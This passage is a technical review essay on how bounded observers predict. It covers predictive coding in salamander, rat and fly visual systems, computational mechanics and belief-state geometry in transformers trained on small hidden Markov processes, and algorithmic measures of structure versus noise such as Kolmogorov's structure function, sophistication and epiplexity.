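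The brain cannot see the bar, so it would have to learn what is predictive from the cells' signals alone. Palmer and colleagues tested whether this is possible by trying all 65,536 ways of sorting the 16 firing patterns of four cells into two classes. An imaginary neuron that fired for only one class could keep, on average, 82 per cent of the four cells' information about their own future activity. A simple weighted sum with a threshold did almost as well as the best rule. The neurons that predicted best also carried more information about the film on the screen, although the film was not used to choose them. *Learning to make external sensory stimulus predictions using internal correlations* (Sederberg, MacLean and Palmer, 2017) studied how such readouts could be learned.

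### How strong is the evidence?

The error bars on the five-cell group run from 0.59 to 1.37. The true value cannot exceed 1, and a value of 0.59 would mean that the cells failed to capture two fifths of the predictive information they could have carried. The measurement is consistent with both an optimal code and a fairly ordinary one.

The choice of groups weakens the result further. Each of the 53 cells belongs to 270,725 possible groups of five. When single estimates are this noisy, the best of many will tend to look good partly by chance, so it is not very surprising that every cell has some group near the bound. Palmer and colleagues answer that a random group of cells should not be expected to work well together, since the brain selects which cells it reads as a group. That is reasonable, but they did not show that the brain reads these particular groups.

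Salisbury, who worked in Palmer's laboratory, avoided the problem by sampling 1,000 groups at random. He recorded from rat retinas. When the bar moved as it had in the salamander study, the groups fell well short of the bound. When it kept its velocity for longer, they held less information about the past but more about the future, and most lay close to the bound. He also tracked moving things in films of insects, plants, water and other natural scenes. Their velocities usually stayed correlated for at least 100 milliseconds and often for several hundred, so the second kind of motion is more natural than the first.

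This is better evidence than the original result, and it suggests that a retina predicts well only for the kind of motion it evolved with. The salamander may be adapted to quicker changes than the rat, though Salisbury also used a different light level and a white bar instead of a dark one. But he also reports in his thesis that 1,000 five-cell groups in the moving-bar experiment averaged 52 per cent of the maximum, so a typical group may be further from optimal than the plots suggest. He points out that both studies are limited because small groups of cells carry so little information that the bound is almost the line I_future = I_past. Better evidence would come from larger amounts of information, where the bound bends and each extra bit about the past adds less information about the future.

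A simple mechanism could also produce much of this, without the cell needing an elaborate model of how bars move. Many ganglion cells respond to the light at one moment minus the light slightly earlier. Salisbury showed that a linear filter of this shape can add a multiple of the bar's velocity to its position, which moves the estimate forward in time. For Salisbury's second bar, this was enough to cancel the retina's delay.

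A salamander also sees much more than a single bar. Nobody can compute the bound for a film of a real pond, because there is no formula for all the pond's possible futures. For natural films, Palmer and colleagues could measure only how well the cells' activity predicted their own later activity, which it did for hundreds of milliseconds.

### A fly's escape and an artificial retina

The purpose of prediction is easier to identify in flies. A fruit fly that sees a threat can finish its escape turn within 40 milliseconds, but its visual system takes about 30 milliseconds to process an image, so visual feedback would arrive when the turn was nearly over. In *Maximally efficient prediction in the early fly visual system*, Wang, Segev and colleagues (2021) asked whether motion-sensitive cells could use what the fly saw at the start of the turn to predict the rest of its body's rotation.

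They found that the cells' output captured nearly half the entropy of the future rotation and stayed close to the bottleneck bound throughout the manoeuvre. This required direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. The three cells that feed the centre controlling the neck were enough to keep all the network's information about the future.

These results come from a simulation, because recording from these cells in a freely flying insect is impractical. Wang and colleagues built a detailed model of the blowfly's network and showed it natural scenes rotating along 65 escape paths that other researchers had recorded in fruit flies, a much smaller species. The study shows that the wiring could support near-optimal prediction during an escape, but not that flies use those predictions to steer.

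In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) compared prediction with the main alternative, that the retina simply compresses the present scene. They trained two versions of the same network of artificial spiking neurons on natural films. One version had to reconstruct the current frame from its recent spikes, and the other had to reconstruct a future frame, usually 128 milliseconds later. Training penalized both versions for the energy their connections used.

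Both versions produced realistic firing rates and irregularities, although the predictive version was slightly closer to real cells. After training, its units fell into four types that resemble the main ganglion cells of primates. "Midget" cells have small receptive fields and give sustained responses, while "parasol" cells have larger ones and respond briefly to change. Each has one type that responds more strongly to light and another that responds more strongly to dark. The version that encoded the present had no parasol-like units. The predictive version also had units that responded to a moving bar before it reached them. When a regular series of dark flashes stopped, 16 per cent of its units fired at about the time of the missing flash, as some salamander and mouse cells do. This response was substantial only in the predictive version.

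Taylor and colleagues then used both versions to predict recordings from macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders. In all five datasets, networks trained to predict did better than those trained to encode the present, and the best results came from networks trained to predict 56 to 128 milliseconds ahead. Predicting further ahead made the match worse. These results support prediction more broadly than the bar experiments do, because they come from natural images and several species. They are also less direct evidence, because the training minimised errors in future frames and did not measure how close any retina comes to a bottleneck bound. The model's receptive fields of each type also left gaps and overlaps that real retinas mostly lack, and some earlier models based on compression had tiled the visual field better.

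### Is prediction enough?

Bialek and colleagues wrote that "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism". They reason that acting takes time, so what an animal senses can help only if it is informative about the world at the moment the animal acts. This is a good argument for discarding information that isn't predictive, but it doesn't explain how an animal with a small memory should choose among the predictive information it can't keep in full.

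Suppose a salamander can keep one bit about its pond. A water plant sways so regularly that one bit about which way it leans now is enough to predict which way it will lean a second later. A shadow on the surface sometimes means that a heron is about to strike, but usually means nothing. One bit about the shadow therefore gives less than one bit of information about the future, so the bottleneck uses the whole memory for the plant.

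One can fix this by making Y the heron's next move instead of the whole future scene, but then somebody has to choose Y, just as somebody had to choose the penalties in rate-distortion theory. Naming one variable is much easier than listing a penalty for every confusion, but the method doesn't help with the choice. Relative entropy also doesn't account for consequences, so a wrong forecast about the heron is penalized no more than an equally wrong forecast about the plant. Wang and colleagues had a better reason than most for choosing their variable, because a fly's rotation during an escape plainly matters to its survival.

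Palmer and colleagues make a more modest claim than Bialek's slogan might suggest. They argue that predictive bits are a tiny fraction of what the senses collect, so separating them from the rest may give an animal much of what it needs. That seems right as a first filter, but even Taylor's network relied on more than prediction. Without the penalty on energy use, the units' receptive fields became broad and indistinct and looked less like those of real cells.

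Other goals may also shape vision. In *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) reviewed the many theories that treat motion vision as optimal for some goal, such as estimating current velocity as accurately as possible or working out the animal's own movement. They found that no single theory dominates, and that successful models combine the demands and constraints of a particular animal and brain circuit. Sachdeva and colleagues likewise expect their optimal codes to match biology only where the animal's behaviour requires prediction, and assume natural selection favours just enough predictive ability to support what the animal does.

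## Transformers trained on small random processes: the least memory for exact prediction

A retina has to discard some of the information that would help predict the future, but an agent with more memory could keep all of it. Computational mechanics, a theory James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, gives the least memory such an agent would need. Applying the theory requires the exact probabilities of a process, which nobody has for a pond or a language. Researchers have therefore tested it on transformers trained on sequences from small artificial processes, for which they can calculate what an ideal predictor would remember.

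### Causal states

Suppose a device prints a random string of zeros and ones. After a one, it is equally likely to print either symbol, but after a zero it always prints a one. Only the last symbol affects what comes next, so an observer can sort all possible pasts into two classes, those that end in a one and those that end in a zero. These classes are the causal states of the process. In general, two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

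Each new symbol extends the past, so it may move the observer to a different causal state. The causal states, these moves and their probabilities make up the ε-machine of the process. The present state and the next symbol determine the next state, so the observer can update its memory without storing the past.

Half of the visits to the "after a one" state lead to the "after a zero" state, which always leads straight back. The device therefore spends two thirds of its time in the first state and one third in the second. The entropy of the causal states is called the statistical complexity, and here it is

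⅔ log₂ 3/2 + ⅓ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits.

Remembering the last few symbols is not always enough. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) also analyses a process in which ones always come in runs of even length. If the last ten symbols are all ones, an observer who remembers only those ten cannot tell whether the run can end now or must include another one. Yet this process also has just two causal states, because the observer only has to track whether the current run's length is odd or even.

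A memory made of causal states predicts as well as the whole past does, because all the pasts in one state give the same forecast. Any other memory that predicts equally well cannot put pasts from two causal states under one label, because those pasts need different forecasts and a label gives only one. Each label therefore determines a single causal state, so the labels have at least as much entropy as the causal states. If the two entropies are equal, the labels match the causal states one for one. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) gave the full proofs that the causal states are minimal and unique, a decade after the basic ideas appeared.

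### Why the memory exceeds what past and future share

The no-two-zeros device shows that exact prediction can take more memory than the predictive information. One symbol in three is a zero, so without knowledge of the past, a symbol has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Given the past, two thirds of the symbols are fair coin tosses and the rest are certain, so the average entropy falls to 0.667 bits. Once the next symbol is known, the past adds nothing about the symbols after it. The predictive information is therefore 0.918 − 0.667, or about 0.252 bits before rounding, while exact prediction takes 0.918 bits of memory.

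The gap arises because the future often doesn't reveal which state the device was in. If the next symbol is a zero, the last one must have been a one. If the next symbol is a one, which happens two times in three, the two states are equally likely and no later symbol can distinguish them. On average, two thirds of a bit of information about the causal state can't be recovered from future symbols. The observer must still store it to forecast correctly before the next symbol arrives.

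If the process with even runs also uses a fair coin whenever two symbols are possible, its two states have the same weights and the same entropy of 0.918 bits. But the number of ones before the next zero is even from one state and odd from the other. Counting those ones therefore always identifies the state, so past and future share the full 0.918 bits.

The gap can also be enormous. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe processes that look almost like coin tossing but have very long-range correlations. Their past and future share almost no information, yet an exact predictor has to store every correlation that improves its forecasts even slightly.

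### Beliefs about a hidden state

Each symbol from the no-two-zeros device reveals its state, but in many processes a symbol only makes some states more likely than others. Mess3, a standard test case, has three hidden states, *a*, *b* and *c*. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x, or moves to either of the other states with probability x each. It then prints the capital letter of the state it is now in with probability α, or either of the other letters with probability (1 − α)/2 each.

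An observer who sees only the letters can at best hold a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. If the belief is the row of probabilities η and the next letter is z, the new belief is

η′ = ηT_z / (ηT_z 1).

The matrix T_z gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state while printing z. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total chance of printing z, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

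Let x be 0.15 and α be 0.6. An observer with no information gives each state a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the belief in states *a*, *b* and *c* becomes 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The process may then change state, so the belief evens out to 48, 26 and 26 per cent before the next letter appears. A second A changes the belief to 73, 13 and 13 per cent, while a B changes it to 32, 51 and 17 per cent.

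Each further letter turns every belief into three new ones, so the number of belief states grows without limit. Because different beliefs give different forecasts, each one is a separate causal state, and the statistical complexity is infinite. Generating the process takes only three states, or 1.58 bits, because a generator is always in one definite state and only has to pick the next at random. Past and future also share at most 1.58 bits of information, because the past can affect the future only through the hidden state.

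Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter maps the triangle into a smaller region of itself, and applying the three maps repeatedly produces a fractal.

### The fractal inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this fractal in a transformer they had trained to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. At each position in its input, a transformer carries a list of numbers (64 in this network) called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The researchers calculated the exact belief state for every input and used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional space that best matched those beliefs. The activations projected onto that plane formed the fractal.

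The shape emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. Regression can impose a shape on data that lack it, so as a control they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. The regression then mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

The network could represent infinitely many beliefs because it stored each one as a position in a plane rather than as a separate memory state. Storing an exact position would still take infinitely many bits, and a computer rounds its numbers, so the network can only approximate the ideal predictor.

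For Mess3, the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities carry the same information, so the experiment could not show which one the network represented. Shai and colleagues separated them with a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit does not help to predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. An ideal observer has to work out the position in the cycle as well as remember the bits, and passes through 36 belief states. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the exact beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. The whole belief was spread across the layers and could not be found in any single one.

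This goes further than the theory requires. A recurrent network, which passes a memory of fixed size from one symbol to the next, must keep the first bit to predict the third. A transformer can look back at its whole input, so it need not store a belief at every position. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The experiment is therefore evidence about what ordinary training produces, and it left open whether the network used these representations to make its predictions.

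### When the exact update does not fit the network

Bayesian updating works through a sequence one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier symbols at once and adds up their contributions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how single-layer networks do this. The network starts from the average belief and adds a correction for each earlier symbol, calculated as though that symbol were the only one observed. The weight of a symbol n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, so when x is 0.15, each step back reduces the weight to 55 per cent of its previous value. The resulting sums also form a fractal, but it differs from the fractal of exact beliefs because the corrections ignore interactions between symbols. The next part of the network,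 which works on each position separately, then bends this shape into something close to the exact beliefs.

If x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections should alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a network with a single attention unit, or "head", represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the network recovered the predicted solution.

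Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on a process that a device with a single quantum bit can generate but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. The ideal beliefs for the quantum device vary in only two dimensions, and both transformers and recurrent networks learned that arrangement. The networks were not quantum, but their activations are ordinary numbers that need not be probabilities of separate states, so they can imitate the quantum bit's geometry. Statistical complexity counts the classical states a predictor must tell apart, so it can be infinite even when a few continuous numbers are enough for prediction.

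### When the exact belief is too large

An exact belief about which of n hidden states a world is in takes n − 1 numbers, and the number of states multiplies with each part the world has. Five parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so an exact joint belief takes 242 numbers. A separate belief about each part takes two numbers, or ten in all. Separate beliefs lose nothing if the parts are independent given what the observer has seen, but otherwise they lose the correlations. For example, if an observer knows that two hidden coins show the same face but not which face, separate beliefs would give each coin a 50 per cent chance of heads and lose the fact that they match.

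Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built a world of this kind from five small processes. The network received only a code number for each combination of their outputs, with no indication that there were five processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its activations. By the same measure, representing a separate belief about each process would take 10 dimensions, and representing a joint belief about all five would take 135.

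They then replaced some of the codes with random ones. A code was now either right about all five processes or informative about none, and the observer could not tell which, so the exact beliefs about the five became correlated. Separate beliefs now gave worse predictions than the joint belief. At every noise level, the networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions at first, within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed there when noise was low, but when it was high they slowly spread into more dimensions and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy.

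Of these experiments, this is the closest to a bounded agent choosing what to discard, and the networks first discarded the correlation between parts. Lack of room does not fully explain this, because networks with 480 dimensions behaved similarly to the main networks, whose 120 dimensions were too few for the exact joint belief. The result shows that training finds the compact, lossy solution first, but it is weaker evidence of where a network that stays too small would settle. A network might also keep some correlations in the small share of variation that the measure ignores.

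*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this reduction in dimensions to agents that react to each other. For two agents with three hidden states each and three possible actions, the paper's formulas give 26 dimensions for a joint belief and 10 for separate ones. Trained transformers represented the agents separately, and in the main test, changing the network's belief about one agent produced the matching predictions.

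They also found that coarse-graining the agents' recorded behaviour can remove this saving and force the network to use more dimensions for prediction. For example, an observer that sees two random bits can store what it learns about each one separately. If it sees only whether they are the same or different, it learns nothing about either bit alone and has to remember the relation between them.

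A network that holds accurate beliefs may also hold information it doesn't need. Causal states are both sufficient and minimal, but a successful regression shows only that the beliefs are present, and a network that just stored its recent inputs might pass a similar test. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) tested networks that had to combine several uncertain cues. Four numbers were enough to summarise the cues exactly, but the networks did not reorganise themselves around that summary, even when the hidden layer was cut in stages from 200 neurons to 6. Recurrent networks also failed to discard unneeded input optimally, even with too few neurons to hold the stretch of raw inputs that exact prediction required. They encoded uncertainty no better than comparison networks that were suboptimal by design. Limiting memory therefore does not by itself guarantee an efficient code. The task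 and training differed from those in the transformer studies, so the results do not directly conflict.

### Merging causal states

Exact computational mechanics assigns two pasts to different causal states if their forecasts differ at all, even if only in the sixth decimal place. The information bottleneck relaxes this requirement when the signal is the whole past and the variable of interest is the whole future. Its penalty depends only on forecasts, so pasts in the same causal state are interchangeable and the problem becomes compressing the causal states.

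The causal states all stay separate when β is very high. At lower values, as Shalizi and Crutchfield pointed out in their 2000 note, the bottleneck discards one bit of memory whenever doing so loses less than 1/β bits of predictive information, and states with similar forecasts begin to merge. Susanne Still, Crutchfield and Christopher Ellison, and later Sarah Marzen and Crutchfield, developed this lossy version of the theory.

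For the device that never prints two zeros in a row, the best lossy memory sometimes forgets a zero but never records one that did not occur. A false record would make the observer rule out a zero that might still come, which carries an infinite penalty. If β is below about 2.7, the best memory stores nothing. At a β of about 3.15, it records half of the zeros, chosen at random. When no zero is recorded, the predicted chance of a zero next is 40 per cent. This memory holds 0.32 bits about the past and provides 0.11 of the 0.25 bits available about the future. Recording every zero provides all 0.25 bits but takes 0.92 bits of memory, so later gains in accuracy take more memory than earlier gains of the same size.

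Exact prediction of Mess3 needs infinite memory, so any finite memory is lossy, but a small one can still predict well. One simple scheme is to divide the triangle of beliefs into small cells and store only which cell the belief is in. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by at most about four, so halving the error in the belief takes at most about two more bits.

Shalizi and Crutchfield recommended the bottleneck for practical compression and causal states for describing the structure of a natural process. A bounded agent usually needs practical compression, but they also pointed out that the bottleneck's choice of β is arbitrary. Another drawback is that the bottleneck compresses the whole past afresh at each moment, while an agent has only its old memory and the latest symbol. These may not be enough to compute the best new memory. The no-two-zeros device avoids this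 problem because its last symbol always determines its state.

### From small processes to language

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expected that exact beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. If a language model represents such beliefs, it must compress them. We cannot learn what it leaves out from experiments in which the beliefs were exact.

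Models trained on ordinary text can at least represent beliefs about small processes presented in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear regression on the models' activations recovered the exact beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations representing one belief with the part representing another, the models' predictions generally shifted to match. This addressed the question the first study left open, at least for predictions of the next letter.

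The models' predictions were much coarser than these R² values suggest. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, typically predicted about as accurately as an observer who used only the last three to five letters. The activations contained enough information to do better, but some of it did not reach the output. Short-range structure can explain some of the high R² values, because activations from sequences with only that kind of structure often scored surprisingly well too. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict nearly optimally.

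Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a small process in ordinary prose by nudging a language model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions as it generated text. The direction followed a random walk around a ring, staying at each position for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A small transformer trained on the text learned to identify the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up. Regression recovered the ideal observer's belief with an R² of 0.49.

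But a second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same test. So most of the first network's 0.49 comes from recognising the eight directions in the text, and only about 0.08 from learning which direction tends to follow which. The first network's representations of the directions gave better evidence of the ring. Of the 2,520 possible ways to order eight items on a ring, the true one best fitted the first network's activations, but not the second's.

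Ordinary text has no known hidden process to compare a model against. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together form a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, in at least one of two versions of the test. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either version. A separate test, which steered the model's writing towards a chosen corner, hardly distinguished the candidates from the random groups. Only one candidate did well on both tests. It seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, though the automatic judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner.

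## Strings of zeros and ones: telling structure from noise

Causal states and predictive information both depend on knowing the probabilities of a process. Often an agent has no probabilities, only a single object such as one photograph or one winter's weather record, and must still decide which features to keep and which to treat as accidents. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s, approaches this problem through the lengths of computer programs.

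### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Switching to a different universal computer changes K(x) by at most the length of a translation program, which is the same for every x. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer also receives y.

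We can compare the complexity of three strings of 1,000 digits, ignoring the few bits needed to state the length and some fixed instructions. One repeats 01 five hundred times, so a very short program can print it and its complexity is close to zero.

Another string records 1,000 fair coin tosses. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. The complexity of the coin-toss string is therefore almost certainly about 1,000 bits.

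The remaining string has 110 ones scattered among 890 zeros, with no other pattern. A program can print it by giving the count of ones and the string's position in a list of all 1,000-digit strings with that many ones. The count takes at most 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possibilities. The list has about 2⁴⁹⁵ entries, so the position takes about 495 bits and the total is about 505.

The coin tosses have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, but they contain nothing to learn because almost all of their 1,000 bits are noise. Measuring how much of a string is structure requires dividing its shortest description into two parts, one for the structure and one for the noise.

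### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov proposed such a division at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. A model of x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Describing x takes K(S) bits to specify the set and log₂|S| bits to pick x out of it, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The structure function gives the fewest bits that remain for the second part when the model can use at most α bits:

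h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

Here are some models of the string with 110 ones:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 digits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with fewer than 128 ones | 3 | 545 | 548 |
| Strings with exactly 110 ones | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| The same, with the first 100 digits fixed | 60 | 445 | 505 |
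| This string alone | 505 | 0 | 505 |

The model "fewer than 128 ones" takes few bits to describe because 128 is one of only about ten powers of two to choose from.

This string's curve starts at 1,000 bits and drops to 495 at α = 10. After that, each extra bit in the model saves only one bit in the second part, and the curve reaches zero at α = 505. The curve for the coin tosses falls one bit for each bit added to the model, from 1,000 to zero, because the only way to improve the model is to memorise tosses. The curve for the repeating string drops to zero almost immediately, since "01 repeated" picks out a single string.

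A two-part description is a program for x, so apart from a constant it cannot be shorter than K(x). A model whose two-part description reaches this minimum is an algorithmic sufficient statistic, and the simplest such model is the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic. For the third string, this is the set of strings with exactly 110 ones. Simpler models miss some of the structure, and more complex ones also store noise. The number of ones is also the ordinary sufficient statistic for a coin of unknown bias. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, proved that a statistic is sufficient in the ordinary sense if and only if, with high probability, it is sufficient in the algorithmic sense.

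A bounded agent that cannot store the minimal sufficient statistic should use the smallest set containing x that its limit α on model complexity allows. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that this set also has the lowest randomness deficiency of any allowed set, up to terms that grow only as the logarithm of the string's length. This holds even if the limit rules out the true source of the data. Randomness deficiency, log₂|S| − K(x|S), measures how badly a set S fits x, as the number of bits by which x is easier to pick out than a typical member of S. The string with 110 ones has a deficiency of 495 bits in the set of all strings and 43 bits in the set with fewer than 128 ones.

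Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain through a narrow channel. The sender can transmit only that it is a picture of rain, and the receiver can place the drops at random. The new picture differs from the original in every drop, but it serves equally well if the original was a typical picture of rain.

### Sophistication and effective complexity

Moshe Koppel introduced the term sophistication in the 1980s for the amount of structure in a string. In the version that Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, developed, a model is a program f that halts on every input, and some input d makes it print x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such model whose two-part description is nearly as short as possible:

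soph_c(x) = min { K(f) : f(d) = x, K(f) + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

The constant c is the number of extra bits the description may use. The requirement to halt rules out a universal computer as the model. A universal computer could print any string from that string's shortest program, so every string would look unsophisticated.

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd used probability distributions as models instead. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) explain in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* that the total information of a distribution is its Kolmogorov complexity plus its entropy. Gell-Mann and Lloyd chose the distribution with the least total information among those for which x is typical, taking the simplest if several tied. That distribution's Kolmogorov complexity is the effective complexity of x. For the third string, a suitable distribution makes each digit a one with probability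 11 per cent. Specifying the percentage takes about 7 bits and the entropy is 500 bits, so the total is close to the 505 bits for the set model.

Sophistication and effective complexity are both near zero for the repeating string and the coin tosses, and at most about 10 bits for the string with 110 ones. Statistical complexity is the counterpart for random processes. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports that using sets, functions or distributions as models changes the result by at most an amount proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. For 1,000 digits that logarithm is about 10 bits, as large as the third string's entire sophistication, so the agreement between model types is informative only for strings with far more structure.

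Sophistication can also be much smaller than the memory an agent needs. Suppose a string consists of ten copies of one random 100-digit block. The model "ten copies of some block" takes almost no bits to describe, so the string's sophistication is close to zero and the block counts as noise. But an agent has to remember all 100 digits to predict the next copy.

### Strings that no simple model fits

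Some complex strings, called non-stochastic strings, are not typical of any simple set. Gács and colleagues give a bound implying that some long strings of n digits have a deficiency of at least about n/3 bits under every model of less than about n/3 bits. In the extreme case, the simplest adequate model of a string is the string itself. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the structure function can take essentially any shape its definition allows, so its curve may stay high over a wide range of model sizes and then drop suddenly when the model becomes large enough.

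An agent is unlikely to meet such strings by chance. If a process has a simple probability distribution, the chance that its output has a deficiency above 20 bits is less than one in a million. A long sequence of coin tosses is usually complex, but it is typical of a simple process. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) consider it a philosophical question whether non-stochastic strings occur in the real world.

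Nobody can prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated. Chaitin showed that any formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any specific string. Finzi and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to sophistication, because a string cannot be much more sophisticated than it is complex.

No program can calculate these measures in general. If a program could compute K, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. One can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs side by side and noting the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. But a shorter program might still be running, and there is no general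 way to tell whether it will finish.

The structure function can be approached from above in the same way, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the randomness deficiency cannot. An agent could therefore keep finding better models of a string without ever knowing how well its current model fits.

### Is the dividing line arbitrary?

The boundary between structure and noise depends on choices that the data do not determine. With a slack of 43 bits, the set of strings with fewer than 128 ones becomes an acceptable model of the third string, and the string's sophistication falls from 10 bits to 3. With a slack of 495 bits, the set of all strings is acceptable and the sophistication is zero. *m-sophistication* (2010) notes that sophistication is unstable when the slack changes.

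In *The problem of Sophistication*, a talk based on *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans raise more serious objections. One involves a universal computer that cuts off every program after an enormous but finite number of steps. Vitányi's definition allows this computer as a model because it always halts. It has a fixed size and gives a nearly optimal description of almost any string anyone will ever encounter. If this model is used to measure sophistication, a novel is no more sophisticated than coin tosses, and only structure that would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to compute can raise the score. They also construct universal computers that penalize every model except a single-string set. On those computers, sophistication equals Kolmogorov complexity, so all the noise counts as structure.

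Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow addressed the problem of slack with coarse sophistication, which treats the slack as a penalty instead of fixing it in advance (*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, 2023). For the third string, the model with exactly 110 ones scores 10 bits with no slack, while the one with fewer than 128 ones scores 3 bits plus 43 bits of slack, so the more precise model is chosen for its lower total. In response to the objection that the model class is arbitrary, *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) notes that different classes and different principles for selecting models give essentially the same measure.

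These replies deal with the slack and the choice between sets, functions and distributions, but not with the time-limited universal computer. That computer has a fixed size and needs little slack, so it keeps the coarse sophistication of ordinary strings low too. A defender could accept this and say that sophistication measures only structure that takes an immense amount of computation to produce, but such a measure is not much use to a bounded agent. Bloem and colleagues suspect that no measure can separate structure from noise objectively, though they admit their arguments for this wider claim are informal.

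Another option is to choose the level of detail in advance. Gács and colleagues observe that the relevant information in a painting may be the scene, the brush strokes or something finer, depending on the viewer's interests. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a similar approach to cream mixing into coffee, which is to coarse-grain the state of the cup and then measure the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of the result. This avoids searching for a model, but the user must choose the coarse-graining.

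### Observers with a time limit

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, makes the division between structure and noise depend on how much computing an observer can do. It applies to a random source of data X, usually a whole dataset, instead of a single string. A permitted model P is a program that can both generate samples and calculate the probability of any given string within a time limit T. The best model P* minimises

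|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to specify the data using it. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term, the part of the data that still looks random to the observer.

The time limit rules out Bloem and colleagues' enormous computation. The model also has to calculate probabilities, which is much harder than running a program that someone else supplies. Finzi and colleagues note that if the definition of sophistication were changed only by putting a time limit on its programs, every string would have trivial sophistication.

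A pseudorandom generator shows how much an observer's time limit matters. It expands a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose it turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and find a short program and 128 bits of noise, while an observer with limited time would find almost a million bits of noise and almost no structure. Finzi and colleagues proved this for observers whose running time grows no faster than a power of the seed's length. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

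A time limit can also increase the amount of structure an observer needs to represent. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a researcher's explanation of the idea, uses the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can produce them by checking every possible text. An observer without time for that would do better with a longer program containing reusable mathematical ideas.

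The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these examples suggest. Finzi and colleagues proved that, if certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the string's length. For a million digits, that logarithm is only 20 bits. The evidence for large amounts of structure in real data comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from training

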